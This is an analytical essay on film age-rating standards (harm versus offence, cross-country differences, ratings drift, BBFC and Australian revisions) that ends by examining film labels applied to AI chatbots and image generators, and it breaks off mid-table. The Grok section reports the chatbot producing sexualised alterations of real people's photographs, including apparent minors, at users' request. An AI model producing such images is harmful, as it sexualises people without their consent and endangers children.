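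Unusual sensitivity also counts for little in judging offence but matters in judging harm. Feinberg gave little weight to offence that only abnormally sensitive people would feel, since otherwise they could veto almost anything. The German guidance tells raters to pay attention to unusually vulnerable children. Both positions make sense, because an easily offended adult can avoid a film, while a vulnerable child may not know to. A board that combined harm and offence into one score would have to treat sensitivity the same way for both.

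Parental acceptability differs slightly from offence, since a father may object to his daughter seeing a film that he would happily watch himself. But like offence, his objection depends on attitudes and does not require the film to cause harm.

### The case for each

Harm is a better basis than acceptability for legally keeping someone out of a cinema. A teenager who is turned away deserves a stronger reason than other people's taste, and a harm test gives some protection to unpopular subjects. If most parents in a country disliked seeing two men kiss, an acceptability test could justify a higher rating, but a harm test would require some reason to think the kiss damages children. Evidence can also correct a claim about harm, at least in principle, which is part of the appeal of a current Australian proposal to rely more on evidence.

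The evidence is often too thin to set an age rating. Researchers cannot ethically show extreme films to randomly chosen eleven-year-olds, and a board can't work out from a general finding about screen violence whether a stabbing belongs at 12 or 15. Raters then rely on their own sense of what is harmful, which may just be their taste. The Swedish and German boards both consider harm, yet they gave equivalent ratings to only seven of the twelve films on Gledoskop's list, counting Sweden's 7, 11 and 15 as equal to Germany's 6, 12 and 16. Sweden was stricter on *Maleficent*, *Dracula Untold* and *Lucy*, and more lenient on *Sex Tape*. The twelfth film, a *Sin City* sequel, got an 18 in Germany, a rating with no Swedish equivalent.

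Expertise might help explain the differences. Leenders and Eliashberg found that boards with specialists in fields such as child medicine or psychology set ages about eight years lower, other things being equal. The evidence is weak because only two of the nine countries, France and Italy, had such specialists, and they were also the two most lenient. Anything else those two countries share could explain the result equally well.

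The main argument for acceptability is that most ratings exist to help parents, who have a legitimate say in what their children watch even when they cannot prove harm. A mother who doesn't want her son to hear constant swearing gets little help from a system that ignores it. Boards can also measure acceptability with surveys, though the answers depend heavily on wording. Acceptability therefore suits advisory ratings better than bans. It is also the basis that transfers least well between countries, because the correct rating depends on which parents a board asks.

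The American approach gives violence a low weight, although violence has the strongest evidence of harm to children among the three kinds of content that Price and colleagues studied. They called this "puzzling", which it is only if ratings are supposed to measure harm. CARA's own test is whether parents agree with its ratings, so the low weight would be a mistake only if parents disagreed with it, and polls suggest that many do.

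### One threshold for the whole world

If a company applied a single threshold to a film or AI model it distributes everywhere, it would overrule some country's standards. A limit of 15 for *Sex Tape* would suit Britain but exclude Swedish children aged 7 to 14, whom their own board admits. Always choosing the strictest national rating would give *Sex Tape* a 15 and *The Expendables 3* a 16, and no country in the table is that strict about both. Such a policy would combine Nordic caution about violence, American caution about swearing and East Asian caution about sex, and would not match any public's standards.

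A more promising approach is to share the description of a work and let each country rate it by its own standard, as IARC's questionnaire does for games. There is fairly good evidence that a description made in one country is useful in another. Follows built his measure of violence from mostly English-language sources, including the BBFC and the Motion Picture Association, yet it correlates more strongly with Norwegian ratings (0.74) than with British ones (0.50). It accounts for about 55% of the variation in Norway's ratings and 25% in Britain's. Norway can evidently apply its own standard without a separate measure of violence.

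Ordinary content advice transfers less well between countries than these measures, partly because it is so selective. Australia's advice for *Oppenheimer* omits the swearing, which the Australian board considered moderate, and Britain's omits the suicide. The Classification Office's entry for *Poor Things* warns of body horror, but the BBFC's advice does not mention it, so a foreign board working only from the British text would miss it.

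The adjectives boards use to describe content also reflect local rating judgments. Both the BBFC and Australia's board described the sex in *Poor Things* as "strong", but Britain rated the film 18 and Australia rated it MA 15+. Australia ties "strong" to MA 15+, so anyone who copies the word from an Australian description also copies part of the rating.

Alberta's entry for the same film is closer to a description that other countries could use. It records frequent use of "the sexual expletive", often in a sexual context, and infrequent violence by hand, weapon and gun with "some blood and detail". A Swedish rater could consider the blood and ignore the swearing, while an American rater could do the reverse. "Frequent" still needs a definition, though, and a count of English expletives may mean little after dubbing.

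The equivalent for an AI model would be a common record of what an output contains, with separate thresholds for each country. The thresholds would still need a source, and language models are a poor one for some countries. When Nayeem and colleagues asked nine models to predict French ratings, 95% of the wrong predictions were too strict.

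## How do rating standards change over time?

A board's standards can change by revision or by drift. In a revision, the board rewrites its criteria and announces when the new ones take effect. In drift, the written criteria stay the same, but raters gradually apply them differently without anyone deciding to change the standard. Drift is much harder to notice because it shows up only when somebody compares old decisions with new ones, and even then it can look like a change in the films.

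### A new category in 1984

Until 1984, American raters had no category between PG and R. That May, *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* was released with a PG rating. Parents' reactions to the violence in films like it led to the new PG-13 rating, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013). PG had covered too wide a range of films to warn parents about content that might disturb younger children.

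Adding PG-13 solved this problem without barring anyone from a film, since the rating is only a caution. But a new middle category can take in films that would have been rated R as well as films that would have been rated PG. In 1985, PG-13's first full year, popular PG-13 films had about as much gun violence as G and PG films. *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* examined 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 and found that violent films that would once have been rated R increasingly received a PG-13. Explicit violence in R films also rose.

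Moving films from R to PG-13 can raise the average violence of both categories. Suppose three PG-13 films have violence scores of 2, 3 and 4, and three R films have scores of 5, 7 and 9. The averages are 3 and 7. If the raters move the film with a 5 down to PG-13, the averages rise to 3.5 and 8, even though the films themselves haven't changed.

### Did American ratings drift?

Researchers call a gradual loosening of standards "ratings creep". In *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, Thompson and Yokota (2004) looked for it in American films released from 1992 to 2003, using content scores from Kids-in-Mind and Screen It, two services for parents. Films with the same rating had more violence, sex and profanity by the end of the period, and Thompson and Yokota concluded that the raters had become less strict.

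The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent* gave the number of films as 1,906 and reported that violence and sex increased in PG films, sex and profanity in R films, and all three in PG-13 films. Thompson told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that films contained "significantly more violence, sex, and profanity on average" than films with the same rating a decade earlier.

Film-makers could have caused such an increase even if the raters' standards had stayed the same. Suppose the limit for PG-13 is always a score of 5. Studios that once made films scoring 2, 3 and 4 could start making films that score 4, 5 and 5, which would raise the average from 3 to 4.7. To show that the limit moved, researchers need to compare films with the same score and check whether a film from 2003 was less likely to get an R than one from 1992.

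The scores might also have drifted, since people assign those too. If the reviewers at Kids-in-Mind became stricter over the years, they would have given newer films higher scores than older ones with the same content. Thompson and Yokota found that the two services' scores correlated well, so a quirk of one website probably doesn't explain the result, though both services could have become stricter over the same period.

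A film critic raised a different objection in the National Catholic Register's *'Ratings Creep'*. Press coverage of the study had compared *The Santa Clause*, a PG comedy, with its G-rated sequel, and many reports said the PG film was milder. The critic pointed out that the first film has jokes about sleeping "buck naked" and a story about divorce, which could upset many children more than anything in the sequel. This is a good reason to distrust the example, but it doesn't explain a trend across 1,906 films.

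The evidence for ratings creep is stronger for violence than for sex. The study of 855 top-grossing films found it only for violence, whereas Thompson and Yokota also found more sex within each of the three categories. The two studies covered different periods and measured content differently. The longer study also included only the biggest hits, so it would have missed a change confined to less popular films.

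The best-known figures concern guns. Brad Bushman of Ohio State University and three researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center studied 945 films, half of the 30 top-grossing films in each year from 1950 to 2012. Coders looked for characters firing handheld guns to hurt or kill a living being, excluding hunting and heavy weapons such as rocket launchers. By this measure, gun violence in popular PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, and in 2012 it exceeded the level in popular R films.

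The coders counted five-minute segments that contained gun violence, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies Continues to Climb Past R-Rated Films*, which updated the group's figures. *G.I. Joe: Retaliation* has 22 segments, nine of which contain gun violence. A segment counts once whether it contains a single shot or a massacre, and whether or not it shows blood.

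The figures are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that violence in PG-13 films had reached the level of an R. The criteria for PG-13 exclude realistic violence that is extreme or persistent, so a fantasy film with constant bloodless gunfire could have met them in 1985 as well as in 2012. The number of films with gun violence also stayed about the same in the R category and fell slightly in G and PG, so standards did not loosen everywhere. Studios may have learned how much bloodless gunfire a PG-13 rating allows.

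The 1985 baseline is also weak, because the sample included only fifteen films from that year and probably just a few of them were PG-13. A rise over 28 years is harder to dismiss, and *The Continuing Rise of Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies, 1985 to 2015*, by the same group, found that it had continued. But the update used the same method, so it doesn't answer the objection that the method ignores blood and realism.

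### Do people get used to violence?

Rating standards may drift partly because people who see a lot of violence stop minding it. In *Parental Desensitization to Violence and Sex in Movies*, an experiment from 2014, 1,000 American parents watched three pairs of short violent or sexual scenes in random order and said how old a child should be to see each film. The average age fell from 16.9 at the start to 13.9 at the end for violence, and from 17.2 to 14.0 for sex. Because the order was random, milder scenes at the end can't explain the fall.

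The researchers suggested that raters might become desensitised in the same way, but most of the effect probably wears off. The average parent had presumably seen hundreds of violent scenes before taking part, and still started at 16.9. If six clips permanently lowered people's standards by three years, that starting age would have been much lower. The experiment is better evidence that raters may judge their fourth film of the day more leniently than their first.

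*Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, found a different mechanism. The researchers randomly assigned 610 parents to watch four 90-second clips in which the shooting was either fairly justified, as in *Taken*, or less so, as in *Training Day*. They removed blood and suffering from the clips to make them resemble PG-13 violence.

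The parents became more upset as they watched, whichever set of clips they saw, whereas desensitization should have made each clip less upsetting than the last. But parents who saw the justified shootings found them increasingly justified and became more willing to let their own child see such films. This suggests that parents accept more gun violence because they approve of the shooter.

But the effect was modest. Romer and colleagues estimated that even a fairly permissive parent would set the minimum age at 15 for the justified violence and at about 16 for the rest. The gap between the two groups grew by 0.08 years, or about a month, with each clip.

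### Following opinion or drifting?

Jack Valenti, who created the American rating system in 1968, told The Harvard Crimson that Thompson and Yokota's study was "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards stay the same from decade to decade. The objection is serious because CARA's raters are supposed to reflect parents' standards. If parents tolerated more violence in 2003 than in 1992, raters who kept to the 1992 limits would have rated films too strictly.

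Valenti's argument works only if parents' standards changed about as much as the ratings did. Romer and colleagues cite surveys in which parents became more accepting of film violence. But the parents in their experiment thought films with bloodless gun violence were suitable from age 15 or 16, and most parents in the Motion Picture Association's survey also thought gun violence was unsuitable for a PG-13. CARA may therefore have moved further than the parents it is meant to follow. Parents in 1985 might have said 17, in which case parents have also become more accepting and CARA is just ahead of them.

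Two repeated measurements could separate these possibilities. First, CARA could mix some little-known films from the 1990s into its raters' ordinary work, without telling them the original ratings. Second, researchers could show a fixed set of clips to a new sample of parents every few years, with the same questions each time. They would need to randomise the order of the clips, since order alone can apparently shift the answers by three years. The combined results would have a fairly clear meaning:

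| | Parents judge the old clips as before | Parents have become more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters judge the old films as before** | The standard is stable, and any increase comes from the films | The board has fallen behind opinion |
| **Raters have become more lenient** | The ratings have drifted | The board has followed opinion |

The bottom-right result would still leave some doubt about whether parents' opinions or the ratings changed first. If raters start passing more gunfights at PG-13, parents will see more of them and may come to consider them normal, and the next survey will then appear to justify the raters' decision. Surveys every few years would help show which changed first.

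A board that rates for harm, as Sweden's does, can't use Valenti's defence either. A scene that gives seven-year-olds nightmares can still harm them after their parents have grown used to it. Such a board would need new evidence about children to justify a lower rating.

### How the BBFC revises its standards

The BBFC tries to keep up with public opinion by holding a large consultation every four to five years. *Classification Guidelines Public Consultation 2019* (2019), the BBFC's report on research from 2018, is the best account of its methods.

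The research began with 32 focus groups, six of them with teenagers. Participants first watched three or four films and filled in a short questionnaire. Each group then met for two hours to discuss one subject, such as violence or discriminatory language, using clips chosen by BBFC staff.

The researchers then completed 10,091 survey interviews. They questioned the general public online but interviewed film viewers at home for 15 to 20 minutes, partly to keep the results comparable with earlier years. Teenagers, teachers and users of the BBFC's website and app answered separate questionnaires. The website's visitors were mostly young men, many of them film enthusiasts with strong views, so the researchers analysed their answers separately.

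Film viewers saw a list of 62 recent titles and said whether they agreed with the ratings of those they had watched. They agreed in 92% of cases. Most of the disagreement concerned films rated 15. Adults tended to think these films needed a higher rating, while teenagers tended to think they needed a lower one.

Changes to the questions and the sample make it hard to compare one consultation with the next. The BBFC's researchers updated the questionnaire in 2018, so they could compare only some of the answers with those from 2013. The share of film viewers in the sample who practised a religion also fell from 29% to 16%, and religious viewers are more likely to think ratings are too low. If 40% of religious viewers and 20% of everyone else wanted a higher rating for a scene, the overall share would fall from 26% to 23% without anyone changing their mind. That fall would reflect a real shift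 in public opinion if the country had become less religious to the same extent, but not if only the sample had.

For the next revision, the agency We Are Family consulted 12,000 people during 2023, according to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences*. More than 11,000 of them answered surveys, according to the Market Research Society's *BBFC’s 2024 Guidelines Research*. The agency also held focus groups, film screenings and parties where teenagers watched films with their friends. For scenes of sexual violence, it used an online community so that people could speak more openly.

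The board was particularly interested in material on the border between two ratings. In Austin (2024), in *Changing with the times*, the BBFC's chief executive explains that the researchers asked whether people would choose the higher or the lower rating for it, and why. The BBFC then turned the answers into new guidelines, which took effect on 1 May 2024:

| Material | Reaction in the research | Change |
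|---|---|---|
| Violence at any rating | Preference for the higher rating when borderline scenes were intense, dark, bloody or sadistic | Higher rating more likely for such scenes |
| Sex at 12A/15 | Concern about length, detail and nudity | 15 more likely |
| Sex references at 15/18 | Little concern, especially in comedy | More lenient |
| Words such as "bitch" and "dick" at PG | Worry that children would repeat them | 12A for some uses |
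| Cannabis at 12A | Slightly more acceptance | More lenient unless detailed, glamorised or frequent |
| Solvent misuse | Existing policy seen as too cautious | More lenient, after expert advice |

Most of these changes adjust an open standard by naming the factors that should count for more. The new position on violence doesn't specify how much blood requires a higher rating, so compliance officers still have to judge whether a scene is "intense". The change on language is closer to a threshold rule because it concerns particular words.

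The previous revision, in 2019, tightened the wording more directly, and a distributor could see what had been removed by comparing the old and new sentences. According to Melon Farmers, a British website about censorship, the 2014 guidelines allowed a 12-rated film to imply sexual violence or to indicate it "briefly and discreetly". From 2019, stronger forms of sexual violence could only be implied.

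Solvent misuse was the only case where public opinion was not enough by itself. The 2019 guidelines said that misuse of aerosols or solvents was unlikely to be acceptable even at 15, because they are dangerous and easy to get. The participants in 2023 thought this policy too cautious, but most of them presumably know little about what makes teenagers copy such behaviour, so the board asked experts before relaxing it. Asking experts makes sense for a rule about harm, but they would have been less useful for deciding whether the word "dick" is acceptable in a PG film.

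Testing borderline clips uses participants' time efficiently, because the ratings of clear-cut scenes are not in doubt. But it may also make the results stricter. Austin notes that participants "regularly erred on the side of caution" over violence. If people choose the higher rating whenever they are unsure, each consultation could slightly lower the threshold for that rating, and the next one would test milder scenes. The relaxed positions on cannabis and sex references suggest that this doesn't always happen.

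### Did the BBFC publish its research?

In March 2024 the critic David Flint complained in *The BBFC Doesn't Know What It Is Doing* (Desperate Living) that the BBFC had announced its new guidelines without publishing the consultation behind them. He wrote that the board usually released the full report, which let critics look for leading questions, but that this time they had to rely on a press release.

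Flint's complaint may have been fair at the time, but it soon went out of date. By June, Austin was writing that the full research report was available online, and visitors can download all the guidelines consultations from the BBFC's *Research* page. The board should still have released the report with the announcement, when most of the press coverage appeared.

A reader commenting under Flint's article, who claimed to have taken part in the online survey, said that a question about violence in the higher categories had offered only three answers: far too much, a little too much, or not sure. If that is accurate, respondents had no way to say that the amount of violence was acceptable. One anonymous comment is poor evidence, but anyone with the questionnaire could check it. The BBFC printed its questionnaires in the 2019 report.

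Flint also objected to changing the guidelines in response to opinion polls, since newspapers can inflame public feeling and the BBFC has long boasted of its expertise. This objection is strongest for rules meant to prevent harm and much weaker for rules on swearing, where the board is mainly trying to predict what parents would want to know.

### What happens to old films?

When the BBFC revises its guidelines, films already in circulation keep their ratings. The board looks at an old film again only when a distributor submits it, for example before a cinema re-release or a new disc. The films in a shop or on a streaming service may therefore carry ratings from several versions of the guidelines.

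*Mary Poppins* was rated U on its release in 1964 and again for a re-release in 2013, but the BBFC raised it to PG when it returned to cinemas in 2024 (Blackwelder, 2024, *'Mary Poppins' gets new film rating in the UK for 'discriminatory language'*). The rating changed because the film twice uses "hottentots", a derogatory name for the Khoikhoi people of southern Africa. In one scene, a character shouts the word at chimney sweeps with soot-blackened faces and then launches fireworks at them.

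The BBFC's *Statutory Classifiers Minutes* (2024) explain why the board re-rated *Mary Poppins*. Discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable at U unless the film clearly disapproves of it, and nothing in *Mary Poppins* shows such disapproval. The decision drew worldwide press attention, and the board's senior officials suggested publishing statements about such re-ratings in future.

The new guidelines can't explain the change, because the BBFC's *Mary Poppins* (2024) entry is dated 23 February, more than two months before they took effect. If the rule for U already meant the same thing in 2013, the board changed how it applied the rule to this film. That would be drift by the usual definition, at least until the board noticed and explained it. Research on discrimination that the BBFC commissioned in 2021 may have made its staff more alert to the word.

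Other re-ratings have raised some ratings and lowered others. ITV (2024) reported that *Fight Club* went down from 18 to 15, while *Ratatouille* went up from U to PG and *Jurassic Park* from PG to 12A. The BBFC has lowered more ratings than it has raised, but this doesn't prove that its standards have loosened overall, because distributors decide which films to submit. They have more reason to pay for a new decision when they expect a lower rating and a larger audience than when they expect a higher rating.

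### Australia's proposed revision

Australia is trying to revise its guidelines for films, games and publications together. The 2025 review, which the Australian Government commissioned, produced 22 proposals:

| Area | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Ratings | A new PG13; MA 15+ to become MA 16+; the same categories for publications as for films |
| Criteria | Clearer definitions; more weight on evidence of harm; equal treatment of sexual content whoever takes part; less weight on interactivity in games, except where they replicate real activities such as gambling; a "themes" element limited to sexual violence, suicide, discrimination and scariness |
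| Process | A community advisory council; one classification per title; updates to old classifications; self-rating by default; more automated tools |
| Public information | Icons; QR codes; a cleaner database with one listing per title; element-by-element ratings for every title; personal settings; published reasons for contentious decisions; views from community groups; an education campaign |

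The proposed PG13 rating would fill the gap between PG and M, which Australia recommends for people aged 15 and over. The American experience suggests that PG13's upper limit will need to be defined more carefully than its lower one. If Australia defines PG13 only as "stronger than PG", raters could gradually give it to films that would now be rated M. The change to MA 16+ is meant to match the minimum age in Australia's social media law, so it would restrict 15-year-olds without any finding that these films are worse for them than previously thought.

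The proposal on evidence is titled "Improved reliance on evidence over morality", but its text calls for the guidelines to "balance" evidence of harm with community concern. It doesn't explain which should take priority when the two conflict. For example, many parents dislike swearing, although there is little evidence that it harms children.

The review's allegation about same-sex scenes is also less certain than it first appears, because elsewhere the review says only that "it has been suggested" that ratings of some sexual content are out of line with community standards and evidence. The proposed rule of equal treatment regardless of who takes part would be sensible even if the allegation were false.

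An advisory council of community members, with no industry professionals, would let the board regularly hear public opinion between large surveys. Its members could hear the arguments and change their minds, which survey respondents can rarely do. But a small council can't represent the country as well as a good sample, and people who volunteer for it may have unusually strong views about films.

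Some proposals are in tension with each other. Under the plan for one classification per title, a rating would change only if the content changed, which would have left *Mary Poppins* at U. Another proposal would let the authorities update old ratings and keep a record of the earlier ones. The plan to make self-rating the default is also hard to reconcile with the review's survey of 1,020 adults and children in September 2025. Almost nine in ten respondents wanted an independent panel to classify content, though about half also supported a role for industry.

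That survey tested whether people understood and liked the ideas, but it could not show whether clearer definitions would make raters agree more often. Before adopting the new definitions, the board could test this by having one group of raters use the old wording and another group use the new wording on the same films.

The government has put the proposals out for public comment but has not yet adopted new guidelines, so raters still use the 2012 film guidelines. The Australian Classification Board's *2026/27 Corporate Plan on a Page* still treats the review and a second stage of wider reforms as unfinished. The board has already made part of one proposed change itself by removing genre terms from "themes" in its list of content advice. In its plan, it also promises to communicate clearly any changes to its internal Board Standards. Such changes could alter ratings even if the guidelines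 stay the same.

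## What happens when an AI product borrows a film rating?

A company that puts a film label on an AI product borrows the name and perhaps some of the criteria, without involving the board that decides what the label means. Meta did this with PG-13 in October 2025, and Elon Musk did it in 2026 with R for Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Australia instead wrote its film categories into its law on online content, which now covers AI chatbots.

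### Meta and PG-13

Meta announced that PG-13 would guide its Teen Accounts. The announcement mostly concerned Instagram posts, but van Soest (2025) reported that the rating would also guide teenagers' "AI experiences". According to Najib (2025), Meta wanted "to really speak the language of parents".

The Motion Picture Association replied that Meta had not contacted it beforehand, and two weeks later its lawyer sent a cease-and-desist letter. The letter told Meta to dissociate "its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the ratings, according to *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’* (Ortutay, 2025). The association objected mainly to Meta's method, which seemed to rely heavily on AI and other automation, whereas CARA's raters are parents who watch a whole film. It also feared for its reputation, since parents whose thirteen-year-old came across something horrible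 in a setting called PG-13 might start to doubt the label on films too.

Meta answered that it had never claimed the association's raters would assess Instagram. In TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*, a Meta spokesperson said the references to PG-13 were accurate and were "nominative fair use". This American doctrine lets people use a trademark to refer to the owner's product, as long as they don't suggest that the owner endorses them.

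The objection to automation would also apply to Kijkwijzer, IARC and Netflix's tool, which all rely on software, but a board can check and change their results. CARA had no such power over Meta's settings, which seems a better reason to object than the use of AI.

In December 2025, Meta replaced "guided by" PG-13 with "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". According to the Motion Picture Association, Meta then agreed to cut its references to PG-13 substantially and print a disclaimer, under the settlement of 31 March 2026, which took effect on 15 April. In the disclaimer, Meta says that the association does not rate or endorse anything on Instagram, that Meta drew on the association's public guidelines, and that "the experience may not be exactly the same". No court ruled on the dispute, so it is unclear whether a company may call its own filter PG-13 against the association's wishes.

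The settlement changed how Meta describes its rules but left the rules themselves unchanged, according to Meta's rewritten announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025). Meta has since extended the setting to many more countries, and still called it a "13+ content rating" in *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026). It added the Asia-Pacific region a month later, according to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts in APAC Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings* (2026). American ratings give unusual weight to swearing, so criteria drawn from them may suit parents elsewhere less well.

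Even in the United States, PG-13 describes Meta's rules rather poorly. Meta hides or stops recommending posts with strong language or marijuana paraphernalia, both of which a PG-13 film may contain. It also warns that teenagers may occasionally still see strong language or suggestive content, as they might in such a film. But CARA's criteria permit that material in the film, whereas much of it will appear on Instagram because a filter missed it.

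Meta offers some evidence that parents approve. Parents supplied more than three million ratings of Instagram content, which Meta used to refine its guidelines. In September 2025 parents in the United States and Britain reviewed posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by a majority of parents, but a post that 45% of parents objected to would not count towards that figure. The parents reviewed posts, so the result is not evidence of what Meta's chatbots write.

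### Meta's rules for teenagers and AI

Meta had particular reason to reassure parents about its chatbots. Earlier in 2025, Reuters had obtained internal documents suggesting that the company's guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Fortune (2025). Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them.

Meta's rules now differ for its general assistant, Meta AI, and its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. Teenagers can't use the characters. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) set out Meta's earlier approach, which limited teenagers to characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, and excluded romance. The characters were also not to engage in "age-inappropriate discussions" of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. In January 2026 Meta paused teenagers'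 access worldwide, including for users who say they are adults but whom its software classifies as teenagers. The notice of the pause was still up in July, and Meta does not seem to have announced a return since. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that Meta plans a new version for teenagers that will keep to similar subjects.

Teenagers can still use the assistant, but it should not give them responses that would "feel out of place in a 13+ movie", according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026). Parents who supervise an account can see the topics of the past week's questions, even those the assistant declined to answer, but not the conversations. In October 2026 Meta extended this to its separate Meta AI app, where parents can also replace the default 13+ setting with the stricter Limited Content, according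 to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). In July Meta had announced alerts for parents when a teenager's chats suggest a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

"Out of place in a 13+ movie" is open to wide interpretation, and it is an odd standard for a conversation. A careful answer to a sixteen-year-old's question about contraception would feel out of place in most films, but she may badly need it. A charming stranger who persuades a girl to keep their friendship secret would fit into a PG-13 thriller, but a chatbot should never treat a real girl that way.

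Meta had to write its own, more specific rules for romance and suicide, the two subjects that probably worry parents of chatbot users most, because PG-13 doesn't supply them. Many PG-13 films are romances, and under CARA's rules a theme such as suicide cannot by itself push a film above PG-13.

### Grok and the R rating

xAI launched Grok Imagine, a generator of images and videos, in 2025 with a "spicy mode" for adult content. In late December, Grok began granting large numbers of requests on Musk's social network X to alter other people's photographs so that the people in them appeared undressed or nearly so, according to Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. Interest exploded after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, according to a news article in the record of a US House of Representatives (2026)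 hearing. At the peak, people used Grok in this way thousands of times an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

AI Forensics, a non-profit, analysed 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About 400 showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty of these showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

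Officials in Britain, France, India, Malaysia and Brazil condemned the images or called for investigations. A European Commission spokesman called them illegal and rejected the word "spicy", the name of Grok's adult mode.

On 14 January 2026 xAI announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block applied to all users, paying or not. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a second, narrower restriction, under which Grok would refuse to *generate* images of real people in such clothing only where the law forbids them.

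Musk first compared Grok with R-rated films during the scandal. He said that its adult mode could show the bare upper bodies of imaginary adults, but not of real people, in line with R-rated films on Apple TV, according to RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship*. On 12 March he wrote on X, "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine," as quoted in Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*.

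The second statement leaves out the exception for real people. Musk may have assumed it still applied, since xAI had announced its restrictions two months earlier. Read literally, though, the March rule would permit some of what the earlier one excluded. An actress may appear topless in an R-rated film because she agreed to play the part, but she has not agreed to let a user generate the same picture of her.

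An R limit would have done very little to prevent the scandal. CARA allows brief nudity even at PG, so a film could show a woman in a bikini and still be rated well below R. Many of the altered photographs were probably no more explicit than that. They wronged the women in them by sexualising real people without their consent, which no CARA rating measures. In Joel Feinberg's terms, the woman in the picture suffers a harm, but film ratings mainly protect viewers.

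Boards do sometimes consider the people on screen. The BBFC required a change to *Poor Things* because of a law that protects children, and a member of Australia's Review Board worried about whether people in real footage had consented. These cases are exceptions because nearly every film a board sees has a cast who agreed to appear in it. The developer of an image generator that accepts photographs can't assume, for any request, that the people shown have agreed.

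### Film categories in Australian law

Australia's Online Safety Act, which took effect in January 2022, uses film categories to define the online material it regulates. Class 1 is broadly material that the Classification Board has refused to classify, or probably would refuse. Class 2 is material that the board has rated, or probably would rate, R 18+ or X 18+. The board never sees most online material, so companies and the regulator have to predict what it would decide.

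The Act leaves much of the detail to codes that industry bodies draft. According to eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes*, the eSafety Commissioner registers a code if it meets the legal requirements and can otherwise impose a standard. The latest codes concern class 2 material and part of class 1, and cover pornography, high-impact violence, simulated gambling, and material about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating.

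Three of the nine online safety codes, those for search engines, hosting services and internet providers, took effect on 27 December 2025, and the other six on 9 March 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025). According to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide*, the second group applies to generative AI and to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner to the user.

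According to eSafety (2026), a companion service can comply with the rules on sexually explicit material either by stopping the chatbot from producing it or by checking users' ages with a suitable method and keeping children out. Adults can therefore still have an explicit conversation with a chatbot, just as they can buy a ticket for an R 18+ film. The service must also provide crisis and mental health information.

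Sources give two different maximum penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer gave a maximum of A$9.9 million for failing to comply with a code, while eSafety says a company that disobeys a direction to comply may have to pay up to A$49.5 million. The second figure is exactly five times the first, probably because Australian law generally lets courts fine companies up to five times the maximum for an individual.

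The best-documented enforcement so far is a demand for information. In October 2025, before the chatbot codes took effect, eSafety sent legal notices to four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. It published its report in March 2026. Most of the services relied on users to state their age, according to CADE Project's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. Nomi and Chub AI told eSafety that they had no dedicated safety staff or moderators. In April, eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) described the regulator's next task as monitoring how companies apply the codes.

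Australia's approach avoids Meta's main problem, because a public authority backs the categories and can punish companies that ignore them. But the boundary between the two classes depends on the same open-ended standards that trained raters disagree about how to apply. When the Review Board split two to one over the footage of Iryna Zarutska's murder, its members were choosing between R 18+ and refusing classification, which is roughly the line between class 2 and class 1. They had written arguments from both sides and hours to consider 28 seconds of video, while a chatbot company has to decide within seconds, many thousands of times a day.

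The boundary between MA 15+ and R 18+ matters more for teenagers. The codes deal with material rated R 18+ and above, so they appear not to cover MA 15+ material. A fourteen-year-old who could not see an MA 15+ film without an adult could apparently get an equally violent story from a chatbot without any breach of the codes. The codes also focus on images and videos, according to the fact sheet, although they cover AI-generated material and AI companions too. Companions mostly produce conversation, and the film guidelines offer little help with that.

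### What a film rating takes for granted

A board rates a finished work, so its limits are hard to apply to a chat that continues for months. CARA, for example, usually allows one F-word in a PG-13 film. If that limit applied to each reply, a chatbot could use fifty F-words in fifty replies. If it applied to the whole account, the chatbot could use the word only once in six months of daily conversation with a teenager. Neither reading fits the purpose of the rule well, because the rule is meant for a work of about two hours.

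Context raises the same difficulty. The lack of other violence in the film counts towards a lower rating for the restaurant stabbing. A novelist who asks a chatbot for that scene alone gets forty seconds of violence without the family drama around it. She can also keep asking for a longer look at the wound. Each request adds little, but after ten the scene may deserve a much higher rating than the first version did, and nobody has judged the final version as a whole.

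Film characters speak to each other while the audience watches, whereas a chatbot speaks to the user. The table lists invented outputs and the American rating that a film with the same material as each might receive.

| Output | Plausible film rating | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| A gory battle that an adult requested for a novel | R | Little, if the user is an adult |
| The same battle in a ten-year-old's bedtime story | R | The child's age |
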